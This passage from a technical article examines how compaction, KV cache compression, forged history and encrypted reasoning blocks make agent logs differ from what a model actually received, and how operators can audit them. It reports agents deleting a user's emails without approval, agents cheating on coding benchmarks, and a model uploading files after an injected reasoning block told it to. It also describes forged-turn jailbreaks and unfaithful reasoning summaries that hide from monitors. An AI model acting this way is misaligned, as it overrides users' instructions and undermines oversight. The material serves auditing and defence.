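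Her account is plausible, but it doesn't settle the cause. Someone suggested that other instructions telling the agent to be proactive might have been responsible. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed one. Accounts of the damage also differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says that the agent attempted to delete emails, while *Fortune* says that the entire inbox was deleted. The main question is whether the summary the agent was working from contained the instruction, and reading that summary would answer it.

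Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in an experiment. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails without approval afterwards in 30 of them.

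The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%), so an agent can also break a rule that is still in its prompt. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, 13 sessions still had deletions. A likely reason is that some summaries had changed the task itself to deleting promotional mail. Repeating a rule doesn't correct a summary that misstates the task, so an investigator needs to read how the summary describes the task as well as check whether it includes the rule.

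### Longer conversations and real coding sessions

In a broader test of compaction, Wang and colleagues studied what they call side constraints, which are user instructions that govern how the model does a task and stay in force on later turns. Removing one leaves the task's goal unchanged. They wrote 15 such constraints and inserted them into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, made up of ordinary chats, agent work with tools, and long research sessions. On average across the summarisers they tested, 17% of the constraints survived.

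Summaries kept a smaller share of constraints as the conversation grew. In the tool-use sessions, the best summarisers kept around 90% at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had less room for each instruction from a longer conversation. Most language-model summarisers did better with constraints near the end, close to the request for a summary. Marking a constraint as important helped somewhat. With one prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 22% of marked constraints, up from 9%.

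To measure behaviour, the researchers gave a model a choice between two actions, one of which broke the constraint. After ordinary compaction, it chose the permitted action about 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. They repeated part of the study with 126 constraints from real software issues, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of them.

Most of these summarisers were fairly small open-weight models, and the long chats were made by joining shorter ones. Salle and colleagues ran stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on real tasks in a coding agent called OpenCode. The benchmarks involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small models. By varying the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, they could make an agent compact its history once or twice in a run or more than 15 times.

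The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse with a low threshold, scoring 0.38 on the paper-reproduction benchmark at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction, so its results are weak evidence about whether the threshold matters.

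The rules survived compaction much less well than the scores. The program-building task had three: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three, and 1.93 were missing by the tenth compaction. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a rule didn't come back once it was dropped. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, although both were given OpenCode's prompt, which included an instruction to keep constraints.

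The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the timing doesn't support the conclusion that they cheated because they had lost the rules. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could instead explain why the rules were lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into a summary.

They also examined 44 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents, and used a language model to extract 269 constraints from them. The next summary kept 81% of these constraints. It lost 6.2% of feature requirements (descriptions of what to build), but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

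### Why the studies are compatible

Violations rise from zero to 30% in one set of results, while scores hardly change in another. This is mostly because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Setting | Rules that survived | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Short sessions, tight summaries | 22% in five models, including attempts to remove the rule | Violations rose from 0% to 30% in the seven-model test |
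| Wang and colleagues | Conversations of 100,000 tokens | 17% on average | In the inbox test, sessions with unapproved deletions rose from 0 to 30 in 100 |
| Salle and colleagues, benchmarks | Coding agents on long tasks | About two of three after the first summary | Scores flat for two models |
| Salle and colleagues, user sessions | 44 real coding sessions | 81% of all user constraints | Not measured |

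A benchmark score mostly reflects whether the agent finished the job. In these benchmarks the goal never changes and the work is saved in files, so an agent that has lost its notes can open the files and see how far it got. But a user's instruction not to touch the billing code isn't in any file. If the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it, and the score may not fall.

The two results differ less than the gap between 17% and 81% suggests. Wang and colleagues usually stated a constraint once, at the start of a very long conversation, and then tested whether it survived. The real sessions contained all sorts of constraints, and more than a third were feature requirements, which the agent's own work tends to keep in the context. People and agents also repeat themselves in real sessions. Even so, over a third of the instructions about how to work were lost in those sessions, and Wang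 and colleagues also found that this kind of instruction survived least.

The quality of the summariser explains much of the rest. With the same prompt and tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex kept almost none. Salle and colleagues think that newer models may write better summaries. If so, the problem will shrink for tasks of this kind, but operators can't assume it will shrink for the cheaper models that often do the summarising. A good benchmark score also isn't evidence that the rules survived.

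### Carrying rules through a summary

The simplest protection is to keep rules in a part of the context that compaction doesn't change. In Chen's tests, rules in the system message survived, and so did rules in the oldest turn when the software kept that turn and cut from the middle. Neither method protects a rule that a user adds halfway through the conversation or one that the agent reads in a document.

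Asking for rules in the summary prompt is easy but unreliable. OpenCode's prompt included this request, with the results above. A prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote specifically about constraints helped, but the survival rate in the chat conversations stayed below 40%.

In a stronger method, which Chen calls constraint pinning, the software stores the rule's exact wording separately and reinserts it after every compaction, so keeping the rule doesn't depend on the summariser. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. Pinning also didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in its original place.

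Pinning can fail when later text in the conversation falsely claims the operator's authority to withdraw the rule. In that case, violations rose from zero to 17%, and adding a label stating that only the operator could change the rule reduced them to 10%. Because the model receives the rule and the false withdrawal in the same prompt, it can't reliably tell which came from the operator. Chen proposes a separate channel for the operator's instructions that nothing in the conversation could imitate, but leaves its design as an open problem. Pinning also requires a rule that the software can quote, so it can't preserve an understanding that builds up over several turns and is never stated in one sentence.

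Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find the rules. It reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the software adds to the end of the summary. Between 90 and 95% of constraints survived this way, and the model working from the summary chose the permitted action at least 93% of the time. Extraction took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. The extractor would miss rules from a tool or a memory file because it reads only user messages, and Chen found that compaction loses those rules too.

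Operators who use these methods still need to test the summary itself. A checker can test whether the new context still implies each rule in force, and stop the agent if it doesn't. The checker is usually another language model, and these models make mistakes. When Chen had three of them score the same 81 episodes, they agreed with each other between 62 and 83% of the time, and one marked every rule as missing, including those that were present. Before relying on a checker, an operator should try it on summaries with known answers, made by adding a rule to some and deleting it from others.

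The operator needs to log each summary in full, along with the prompt that produced it, the name of the model that wrote it, the turns it replaced and any text the software inserted afterwards. Anyone can then read the assembled prompt to check whether it contained a given rule.

### Evicting entries from the cache

The model can lose access to the rule even when the rule is in the assembled prompt and the log records every token number. Cache eviction deletes some tokens' keys and values to save memory, and checking the first equality, $T = P$, can't detect this.

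An eviction policy determines which entries to keep. StreamingLLM, one of the simplest, keeps the first few tokens and a window of the most recent ones. Other policies keep the tokens that have received the most attention so far, or the ones that the last part of the prompt attends to most. All of these are heuristics for predicting which tokens later steps will need.

The attention formula shows what a wrong guess does. Write $w_i = \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})$ for the unnormalised weight of token $i$, and let $S$ be the set of tokens that the server kept. The output is now an average over $S$ alone:

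$$\hat{o}_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}$$

The weights still add up to one, because the remaining tokens take over the share of those that have gone. Nothing marks the gap. Let $\rho$ be the share of attention that the evicted tokens would have received, and $\bar{e}$ the weighted average of their values. The original output is $o_t = (1-\rho)\,\hat{o}_t + \rho\,\bar{e}$, so the error is

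$$o_t - \hat{o}_t = \rho\,(\bar{e} - \hat{o}_t)$$

This holds for one attention head at one step, for a fixed query. The error is small if the evicted tokens would have received little attention, or if their values resembled the attention output from the remaining tokens. But $\rho$ depends on the current query. A rule against deleting files may receive almost no attention while an agent reads documentation and a great deal when the agent is about to delete something, by which point the rule's entry may already have been evicted.

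If the server evicts the rule's entries after prefill, the entries of later tokens still carry some information from the rule. Its influence can therefore weaken without disappearing, which makes the effect of eviction hard to predict from a list of deleted entries.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025; a different Chen) tested five eviction policies on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The tests began with 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction. As the policies evicted more of the cache, some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others, a difference that average accuracy would have hidden.

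Their main case was a system prompt that told the model how to answer and also told it to keep these instructions confidential. The researchers compressed only the system prompt's cache, then either gave the model an ordinary request or asked it to reveal the instructions. When the confidentiality part came first, the model still followed the answering instructions well under most compression policies, even at high compression, but it increasingly revealed them. An operator who checked only the quality of ordinary answers would have noticed little wrong.

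At the highest compression, leaks became less frequent again because the model had lost the text it would have revealed. Fewer leaks could therefore mean either that the confidentiality rule was working or that the model had lost almost all of the context. When the researchers put the confidentiality part last, the model followed the answering instructions less well instead, though the size of the effect varied with the model and the policy.

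The cause was partly that the policies deleted more from one instruction than from the other. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues made each policy keep the same fraction of both. If the two parts have $n_X$ and $n_Y$ tokens, and the policy keeps $b_X$ and $b_Y$ of them, the condition is

$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

They also tried exempting a key phrase of the confidentiality rule from eviction. To compare results, they averaged the gain in instruction-following and the reduction in leaks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal treatment improved StreamingLLM on Llama3 by 0.22, a large gain. For H2O, a policy based on accumulated attention, the gain was 0.006 with an uncertainty of 0.013, so the true effect could easily be zero.

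Keeping equal fractions isn't sufficient. A policy called K-Norm, which selects entries by the length of their key vectors, already kept nearly equal fractions, but it still lost both instructions because it kept the wrong tokens. Both models in the study are old, and the researchers compressed a fixed prompt once instead of evicting continuously during a conversation, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. But the uneven loss follows from how eviction works, and anyone who deploys it should expect to have to test for that loss.

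Models still perform much worse when newer eviction methods compress the cache heavily. In *Verify Before You Fetch*, Kumar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested two of these methods, KVzip and Fast KVzip, on tasks that involve finding or using information in long texts. With an eighth of the cache left, Qwen3-4B kept about two thirds of its normal performance, but Qwen3.5-9B kept only 17%. With a thirty-second left, neither model kept more than 11%. These tests don't directly measure whether a model still follows rules, but a model that can't find a fact in its prompt can hardly be relied on to find an instruction.

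### Storing keys and values at lower precision

Quantisation saves memory without deleting any token. The server stores each number with fewer bits, rounding it to one of a limited set of levels. With $b$ bits spread evenly over a range from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$, the distance between levels and the largest possible error are

$$\Delta = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad |\hat{x} - x| \le \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

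Eight bits give 256 levels and four bits give 16, so the steps at four bits are 17 times as wide. The cache for the 100,000-token conversation with Qwen3-8B takes 14.7 GB at 16 bits. At four bits it takes about 3.7 GB, plus a little for the ranges.

An error in a value changes the attention output in proportion to that token's weight. An error in a key has a nonlinear effect, because the weight depends on the exponential of the key's dot product with the query. If rounding shifts the scaled dot product by 0.1, the token's unnormalised weight changes by about 10%. A shift of 1 multiplies or divides it by about 2.7. The instructions are all still in the cache, but the model may attend to them more or less than it would have without the rounding.

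Whether this counts as a state mismatch depends on the reference cache. A four-bit cache differs from a 16-bit one by far more than ordinary rounding error, but it may closely match a cache rebuilt with the same four-bit settings. An investigator who doesn't know that the server used quantisation could mistake deliberate compression for damage or tampering.

### Bounding the error

VerKV, a system by Kumar and colleagues, estimates the error that compression causes at each step and gets more data if the estimate is too high. It keeps a small part of the cache on the graphics processor and the complete cache in the computer's main memory, so compression never permanently deletes anything.

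The small part contains tokens that a scoring method rates as important, plus a random sample of the rest. The system picks each sampled token with a known probability, so it can estimate what the missing tokens would have added. It also keeps a sketch, a very coarse copy of the keys, to estimate which missing tokens matter for the current query.

The guarantee has two settings, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With the defaults of 0.05 and 0.1, the relative error should exceed 5% in at most one case in ten. The quantity that VerKV bounds is the denominator of the attention formula, $D = \sum_i w_i$, which is the total weight over all tokens. Its bound on the relative error is

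$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{D}\left(\beta + \frac{b\,\ell}{3} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{b\,\ell}{3}\right)^2 + 2V\ell}\,\right), \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The bound is the weight that the estimate leaves out by design, plus an allowance for an unlucky sample, all divided by the total weight. The weight left out is $\beta$. VerKV reduces the contribution of some tokens because a rarely sampled token with a large weight would make the estimate vary widely between samples. The allowance depends on $V$, the variance due to sampling, and on $b$, the most that any single token can move the estimate. It also grows as $\delta$ gets smaller, since more certainty requires a wider margin.

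Suppose $D = 100$, $\beta = 0$, $V = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, which are invented values. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\ell$ is about 3.0 and the bound is $(0.5 + 2.5)/100$, or 3%. That is under the 5% tolerance, so the system goes ahead. If $V$ were 9, the bound would be about 7.9%, and the system would fetch tokens from main memory, starting with those that lower the bound most. Once the system has a token's exact contribution, that token no longer adds to $\beta$, $V$ or $b$.

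In tests with Qwen3-4B, fewer than 0.7% of attention computations exceeded the tolerance when the researchers gave VerKV exact attention weights for its error estimate. Without fetching, between 11 and 87% did, depending on how strict the tolerance was. Exact weights aren't available in real use, because computing them requires the keys that the system is designed to avoid fetching. With its practical sketch, which stores a quarter of each key at two bits per number, VerKV exceeded the guaranteed failure rate at tolerances of 1, 5 and 10%, and stayed within it only at 30%. The default setting therefore doesn't meet its stated guarantee. The mathematics behind the guarantee assumes a perfect sketch, and the researchers leave the effect of sketch errors to future work.

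The bound also covers only the total weight in one attention head at one step. For plain eviction, the error in that total is exactly $\rho$, the missing share of attention. The error in the output also depends on how far the missing values differ from the rest, and a short rule might have little weight but unusual values. Bounding the output error would require a similar result for the numerator, which VerKV doesn't implement. The bound also doesn't limit how much the model's final answer changes after dozens of layers have each added an error.

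In practice, the system works much better than eviction alone. With 1/32 of the cache on the graphics processor, the three models kept between 80 and 95% of their normal performance. But the complete cache still has to fit in main memory, and most attention computations have to fetch data from it.

### Records and tests for a compressed cache

The operator needs to log the compression settings for each call: the eviction policy, the fraction it keeps, any exempted tokens, the number of bits per stored value, and for a method like VerKV the tolerance and the random seed. Let $s$ stand for all of these. The second equality then becomes

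$$C \approx F_s(P)$$

where $F_s(P)$ is the cache that a fresh prefill produces under the same settings. A mismatch here points to a fault or tampering. The comparison between $F_s(P)$ and the uncompressed $F(P)$ answers a separate question, which is how much the compression itself took away.

A list of the surviving entries is also worth keeping. With one bit per token for each of Qwen3-8B's 288 key-value heads, the list for a 100,000-token conversation takes 3.6 MB. If the server keeps evicting entries while the model writes, the log also has to include the time of each deletion. At four bytes per time, it takes about 115 MB. An investigator can use either list to work out how much of a particular rule was left when the model acted.

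K-Norm's results show that the amount of a rule left in the cache doesn't establish whether the rule still works. To find out, the operator has to run the model twice on a request that would break the rule, once with the full cache and once with the compressed one, and repeat this for each rule that matters. If the model breaks the rule only with the compressed cache, the obvious first repair is to exempt the rule's tokens from eviction. Repeating the two runs will then show whether the exemption covered the right tokens.

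## Tying stored history and encrypted reasoning to the turns that produced them

A log can match the assembled prompt token for token and still be wrong about who wrote the earlier turns. Many model APIs are stateless, so the server treats each request as independent and the client resends the conversation each time. OpenAI documents this as the way to manage a conversation manually. Whoever holds the history can change it between requests. If someone adds an answer that the model never gave, the server puts it in the prompt like any other, and the request log shows the same text. $T = P$ holds and the KV cache is correct for that prompt, but the transcript attributes a person's words to the model.

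### Forged turns and edited histories

The chat template puts the same markers around a forged answer as around a real one, so the model continues from both in the same way. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used false history to make models answer harmful requests. API callers could set the earlier assistant turns directly, and the researchers found that users of some chat websites could get the same result through the text they typed. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the method succeeded 89% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 82% with GPT-4o, given ten attempts. Both models are now old. The method also used other tricks, such as disguised wording, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the false history.

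Providers have since blocked one form of this. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject a request that ends with a partly written assistant turn, which callers could once use to write the start of the model's answer. But callers still supply the finished turns before that. Even if a model sometimes recognises a turn it didn't write, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on this.

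An operator can get such evidence by saving every response and checking the assistant turns in later requests against the saved copies. A turn that matches no earlier response came from somewhere else. Developers often write sample answers to show a model the format they want, so a mismatch isn't always suspicious, but the log should mark those turns as the developer's.

Someone can also change the history after the model has answered. MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes intruders who edit or delete messages, or create new threads, to hide what they did, such as making a lasting change to the model's behaviour or trying to find out private information about the user. They need the user's login tokens or direct access to the chat program. Many chat programs load the history only once, at startup, so the user may not notice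 the change. The entry gives no count of real cases.

Unlike a forged turn, which affects the model's next answer, a later edit affects only what readers of the history believe. The token numbers the server recorded at the time would expose the edit, unless the intruder could change them too.

### Items that the log's holder can't read

Customers can't read some parts of the history they store. Each thinking block from the Claude API has a `signature` field, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The block may also contain readable text, which Anthropic says is a summary written by a different model. On Claude 5 and later models, the text field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning.

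When the client sends the thinking block back, the server decrypts the `signature` field and puts the original reasoning in the prompt. The model never receives the summary. A log with summarised thinking therefore contains a summary that was never in any prompt, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning the model received. The same applies to the short progress notes that some Claude models write between tool calls. The customer reads a summary, and the model later gets the whole note.

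The summary can also mislead. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered the text of encrypted blocks and compared some of it with the summaries. For one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning describes a methodical solution using the law of cosines, but in the recovered reasoning the model begins by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer. A monitor reading only the summary would have missed this. The researchers report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but don't give a rate. They also relied on another model to transcribe the reasoning, so they couldn't guarantee every word. On 120 programming problems, though, the length of the recovered text closely tracked the number of reasoning tokens the API reported.

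Some blocks have no readable part. Anthropic's API may return a `redacted_thinking` block when it withholds reasoning for safety reasons. A logger that selects reasoning blocks by the type name `thinking` silently omits these, leaving gaps in its log.

OpenAI also encrypts the result of compaction, an item it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The item contains the state and reasoning that the model needs to continue, and the client may then drop everything before it. If the logger stores only the latest request, the log loses the readable turns and begins with a string that nobody outside OpenAI can read. An investigator would most want to read the text at this point, because summaries often lose rules.

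The item can also affect which tools the model has. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction saves its definition inside the encrypted item, so the model can still call the tool when the readable part of the request no longer mentions it. When the developer triggers compaction explicitly, the item omits these definitions and the developer has to supply them again. The log therefore needs to include the original definition and show whether compaction was automatic or explicit.

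### What a monitor can record about them

A monitor can identify an opaque item without being able to read it. For each item, it can store the exact bytes or a hash of them, the type, the length, the position in the conversation, the model that produced it, and the ID of the response that first contained it. For reasoning, it can also store the reported token count. Length is a rough guide to how much the model reasoned. In Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that length can also leak a secret if someone asks the model to reason for longer when the secret has a particular value.

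With these records, the monitor can check that every opaque item in a new request matches one from an earlier response in the same conversation. An item with no match came from elsewhere. In one such case, Panfilov and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reasoning block from another session that contained an instruction to upload presentation files to an outside server. When asked for an unrelated script to edit a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the file. The instruction appeared nowhere in the readable conversation, but the block's hash would not have matched any recorded from that conversation.

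Operators should also treat logs with encrypted blocks as sensitive, even after removing private data from the readable text. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 315,320 blocks from 6,708 published agent sessions and found private information in 328 of the sessions. In sessions from real users, 64 of the 704 private items recovered were missing from the visible conversation. Either the model had obtained them from its memory, or the user had deleted them from the text without knowing that the block still contained them.

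### Why an intact block can be in the wrong place

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the provider computes from a block with a secret key. For a block $b$ and key $k$,

$$\tau = \mathrm{MAC}_k(b)$$

When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag and compares the two. If anyone without the key has changed $b$, the tags differ. But the tag depends only on the block, so a match doesn't verify the conversation around the block.

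The Cryptography Engineering post demonstrated this gap in May 2026. Altering the encrypted data in a block from Anthropic or OpenAI always produced an error, but unaltered blocks worked out of order, in other sessions and in other accounts. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account. Green then moved the block to a session under another account, and the number reappeared there. He concluded that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers.

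Neither provider treated what he reported as a serious vulnerability. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the result, and Anthropic saw no security implications. Panfilov and colleagues then showed that blocks were also largely interchangeable between models, at Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. After they told the providers, their attacks stopped working.

The remedy they propose is to include the context in the tag. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for everything that came before the block, and $H$ for a hash function, a provider could compute

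$$\tau = \mathrm{MAC}_k\big(b \,\|\, H(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. A change to any earlier item changes the hash, and the old tag no longer fits. Copying the whole conversation along with the block would still pass, unless the tag also covers the account. This binding has a cost, because ordinary software edits histories all the time, for instance to compact them or to switch models.

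### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic introduced a check of this kind, called preserved thinking, in 2026. Its developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, lists three things that can determine whether the model receives a returned block.

The first is what came before the block: the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. If the client has changed any of these, every thinking block after the change fails. By default, the API can then return an error stating that the block belongs to a different conversation. A developer can instead set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` so that the API drops the failing blocks and the model answers without them. The response lists the dropped blocks in its `input_transformations` field. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, recommends dropping the blocks and logging that field to audit edits to a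 transcript.

Suppose a conversation has two turns, each with a question, a thinking block and an answer. If someone edits the first answer, the second thinking block fails its check but the first passes. If someone edits the system prompt, both fail. If someone edits the second answer, neither fails, because no thinking block comes after it. Anything after the last thinking block is therefore unprotected until the model reasons again.

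The model also matters, since each Claude model can read blocks only from certain others. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read those from Claude Fable 5.1. The API drops unreadable blocks from the request without an error. The client's history doesn't change, so if the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, that model receives the block again. A logged block may have been in the prompt for the third turn, missing for the fourth and back for the fifth. To work out which turns included it, a reader needs the name of the model that answered each one. The model may have changed without the developer's involvement if a router or a fallback after a refusal chose another one.

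For Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the third condition is the account. Anthropic ties each block from these models to the account whose request generated it and to any linked accounts. If an unrelated account sends such a block, the API leaves it out of the prompt without raising an error.

According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the check on earlier messages applies to all API accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Two customers can therefore send the same edited history to Opus 5.5 and get different results, so a log needs to identify the account as well as the model.

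Anthropic's stated purpose is to prevent distillation, meaning training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside a block by editing the conversation before that block. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. The account condition also protects people who share a transcript without realising that its blocks contain private data.

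### How OpenAI's check differs

OpenAI advises developers to leave everything before a reasoning item (the prefix) unchanged. Starting with GPT-6.2, its API removes a reasoning item if the client has inserted or edited content earlier in the history. OpenAI gives the same purpose as Anthropic, which is to guard against distillation, but it handles some changes differently.

| Change to the conversation | Claude models with preserved thinking | GPT-6.2 and later |
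|---|---|---|
| Edit to an earlier message | Error, or the API drops the block if the developer has chosen that | The API removes the reasoning and reports `prefix_mismatch` |
| Deletion of a whole earlier message | Same as an edit | Not enough by itself for removal |
| New message at the end | Earlier blocks remain valid | Earlier reasoning remains valid |
| Switch to an unrelated account | For four models, the API drops the block without an error | The API removes the reasoning and reports `organization_mismatch` |
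| Switch to a model that can't use the reasoning | The API drops the block without an error | The API removes the reasoning and reports `model_mismatch` |

For a log, the most important difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks is how they treat deletions. If a client deletes only the user message that forbade an action, the deletion doesn't cause OpenAI's check to remove the later reasoning, so the presence of that reasoning doesn't show that the history is complete. OpenAI may allow deletions because clients drop old items after compaction. Anthropic's stricter check gives better evidence, but it causes more failed requests for developers who edit histories for good reasons.

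OpenAI also compares the `safety_identifier`, a label that developers can attach to each end user. If the label differs between the request that produced the reasoning and the one that returns it, the API removes the reasoning and reports `end_user_mismatch`. Adding the label partway through a conversation also triggers this.

### What the binding proves

When a Claude model accepts a block under preserved thinking, and the response reports no dropped or excepted blocks, the customer has good evidence that a Claude model produced this reasoning after this history. An investigator could check a stored log the same way, by resending the conversation from the original account with the option to drop failing blocks and seeing which ones failed. This works only while a model that can read the blocks is available.

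The check doesn't establish what the reasoning contains, because a bound block is still unreadable and its summary is no more faithful than before. The check also examines the request, not the log, so it doesn't protect a logger that saves something other than the request.

Someone who wants to rewrite a conversation can also remove the thinking blocks. Outside a round of tool use, Anthropic lets clients omit thinking from earlier turns, as long as they don't leave out a block between two that they keep. If a history has no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to check and accepts it. An investigator should therefore ask why blocks are missing from a log if the model normally produces them.

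Finally, only the provider can verify the tag. Anthropic calls the field a signature, but in testing Green found no sign of a public-key signature, which anyone could check without being able to forge it. With a MAC, the key that verifies a tag can also create one, so an outside auditor has to trust the provider's answer, and the binding can't serve as evidence against the provider.

### Chaining the entries of a log

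An operator can bind the whole log together, including the parts with no reasoning in them, by using a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value such as zero. The fields in the content need clear boundaries, or two different entries could produce the same joined string.

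The following log has three entries. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are usually 64 characters long.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a list of unused tables and forbids deleting any | 0000 | 5b2e |
| 2 | The agent lists four unused tables | 5b2e | 91c7 |
| 3 | The agent deletes one of them | 91c7 | d40a |

If someone later removes the prohibition from entry 1, the entry's hash changes to, say, 8f13. Entry 2 still contains 5b2e as the previous hash, so the mismatch reveals the change. Swapping two entries or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

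But anyone who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute every hash from the changed entry onward. The forged log would be consistent with itself and end in a different value, perhaps 27bd. Only someone who had kept a copy of d40a elsewhere would notice. Cutting entries off the end needs no recomputation, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. The operator therefore has to regularly send the latest hash and the entry count to someone who can't change the log.

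Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, adapt this method to chat services. Each entry in their system is one question with its answer, and its hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, Q_i \,\|\, A_i \,\|\, m_i \,\|\, f_i \,\|\, t_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is the user's prompt, $A_i$ the answer, $m_i$ the model and its settings, $f_i$ any uploaded files and $t_i$ the time. A single chain isn't enough for a chat service, because users edit old questions and regenerate answers, and each time they do, the conversation branches. The system keeps one chain per branch and combines the last hashes of all branches into a single hash for the conversation. It then combines those into one for the account. When a user deletes a conversation, a special deletion hash takes its place, so the record still shows that there was something to delete.

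In a test with 21 kilobytes of text, the security data increased storage by 0.9%, and the cryptographic operations took at most a few milliseconds.

For an investigator, the system's main weakness is that it records $Q_i$, the text the user typed, and not the assembled prompt. Templates, edits and summaries can make the two differ. An operator who wants to prove what the model received should include the prompt's token IDs in each entry, along with the opaque items and any edits the server reported.

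### Who should hold the keys

A signature on the latest hash shows who vouched for the log at that point. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the system by Xing and colleagues, the user and the server each sign the account's hash with their own key, so neither can change the history alone or later deny having confirmed it. If a dishonest server shows different histories to a user's laptop and phone, the two devices can prove it by comparing the signed hashes.

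This arrangement suits a dispute between a customer and a provider. It protects outsiders less well, because a user and a server who cooperate can sign any history they like. A regulator would want a third party to receive the hashes during the conversation. The design also leaves out secure key storage in hardware, key replacement and recovery after a theft. All of a user's devices derive the same signing key, so an intruder who extracts it from one device can sign for the user everywhere.

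Inside a company, the program that serves the model shouldn't be able to use the signing key freely, and an AI agent under observation shouldn't have access to it at all. A separate logging service can hold the key, accept new entries and refuse to sign a replacement for an old one. Auditors need only the public key to check the signatures.

An older design limits the damage if an intruder takes over the logging machine. Xing and colleagues trace it to Schneier and Kelsey, who combined a hash chain with a key that changes over time. In a simple version, the machine computes a tag for each entry, derives the next key and erases the old one:

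$$\tau_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(h_i), \qquad k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

A hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so an intruder who finds $k_{i+1}$ can't work out the previous key, $k_i$, and can't forge tags for earlier entries. An auditor who kept the first key offline can recompute every key. The intruder can still write false entries from then on.

### Why a chain can preserve a false entry

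A hash chain shows that the entries are in their original order and that nobody has changed them since a trusted party received the latest hash, but not that they were true when the logger wrote them. If the logger recorded a full conversation while the server gave the model a summary, the chain preserves a record that doesn't match what the model received. If a client sent a forged assistant turn, the chain shows only that the turn was in the request.

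An event that the logger never recorded also leaves no gap in the chain. To find these omissions, the operator needs a second record from a different program. The client can store a hash of every request it sends and every response it receives, and the server can do the same. A request ID that appears on only one side means an entry is missing, and different hashes for the same ID show that the request or response changed in transit. If one company controls both programs, an auditor can also compare the entries with bills or with logs from the tools the agent used.

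### Logs in court and in law

Courts already receive chat logs as evidence. Xing and colleagues cite the affidavit in *United States v. Rinderknecht*, which used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT to infer his intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted conversations as evidence that a product was defective. The authenticity of these records rested on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody had altered the platform's logs.

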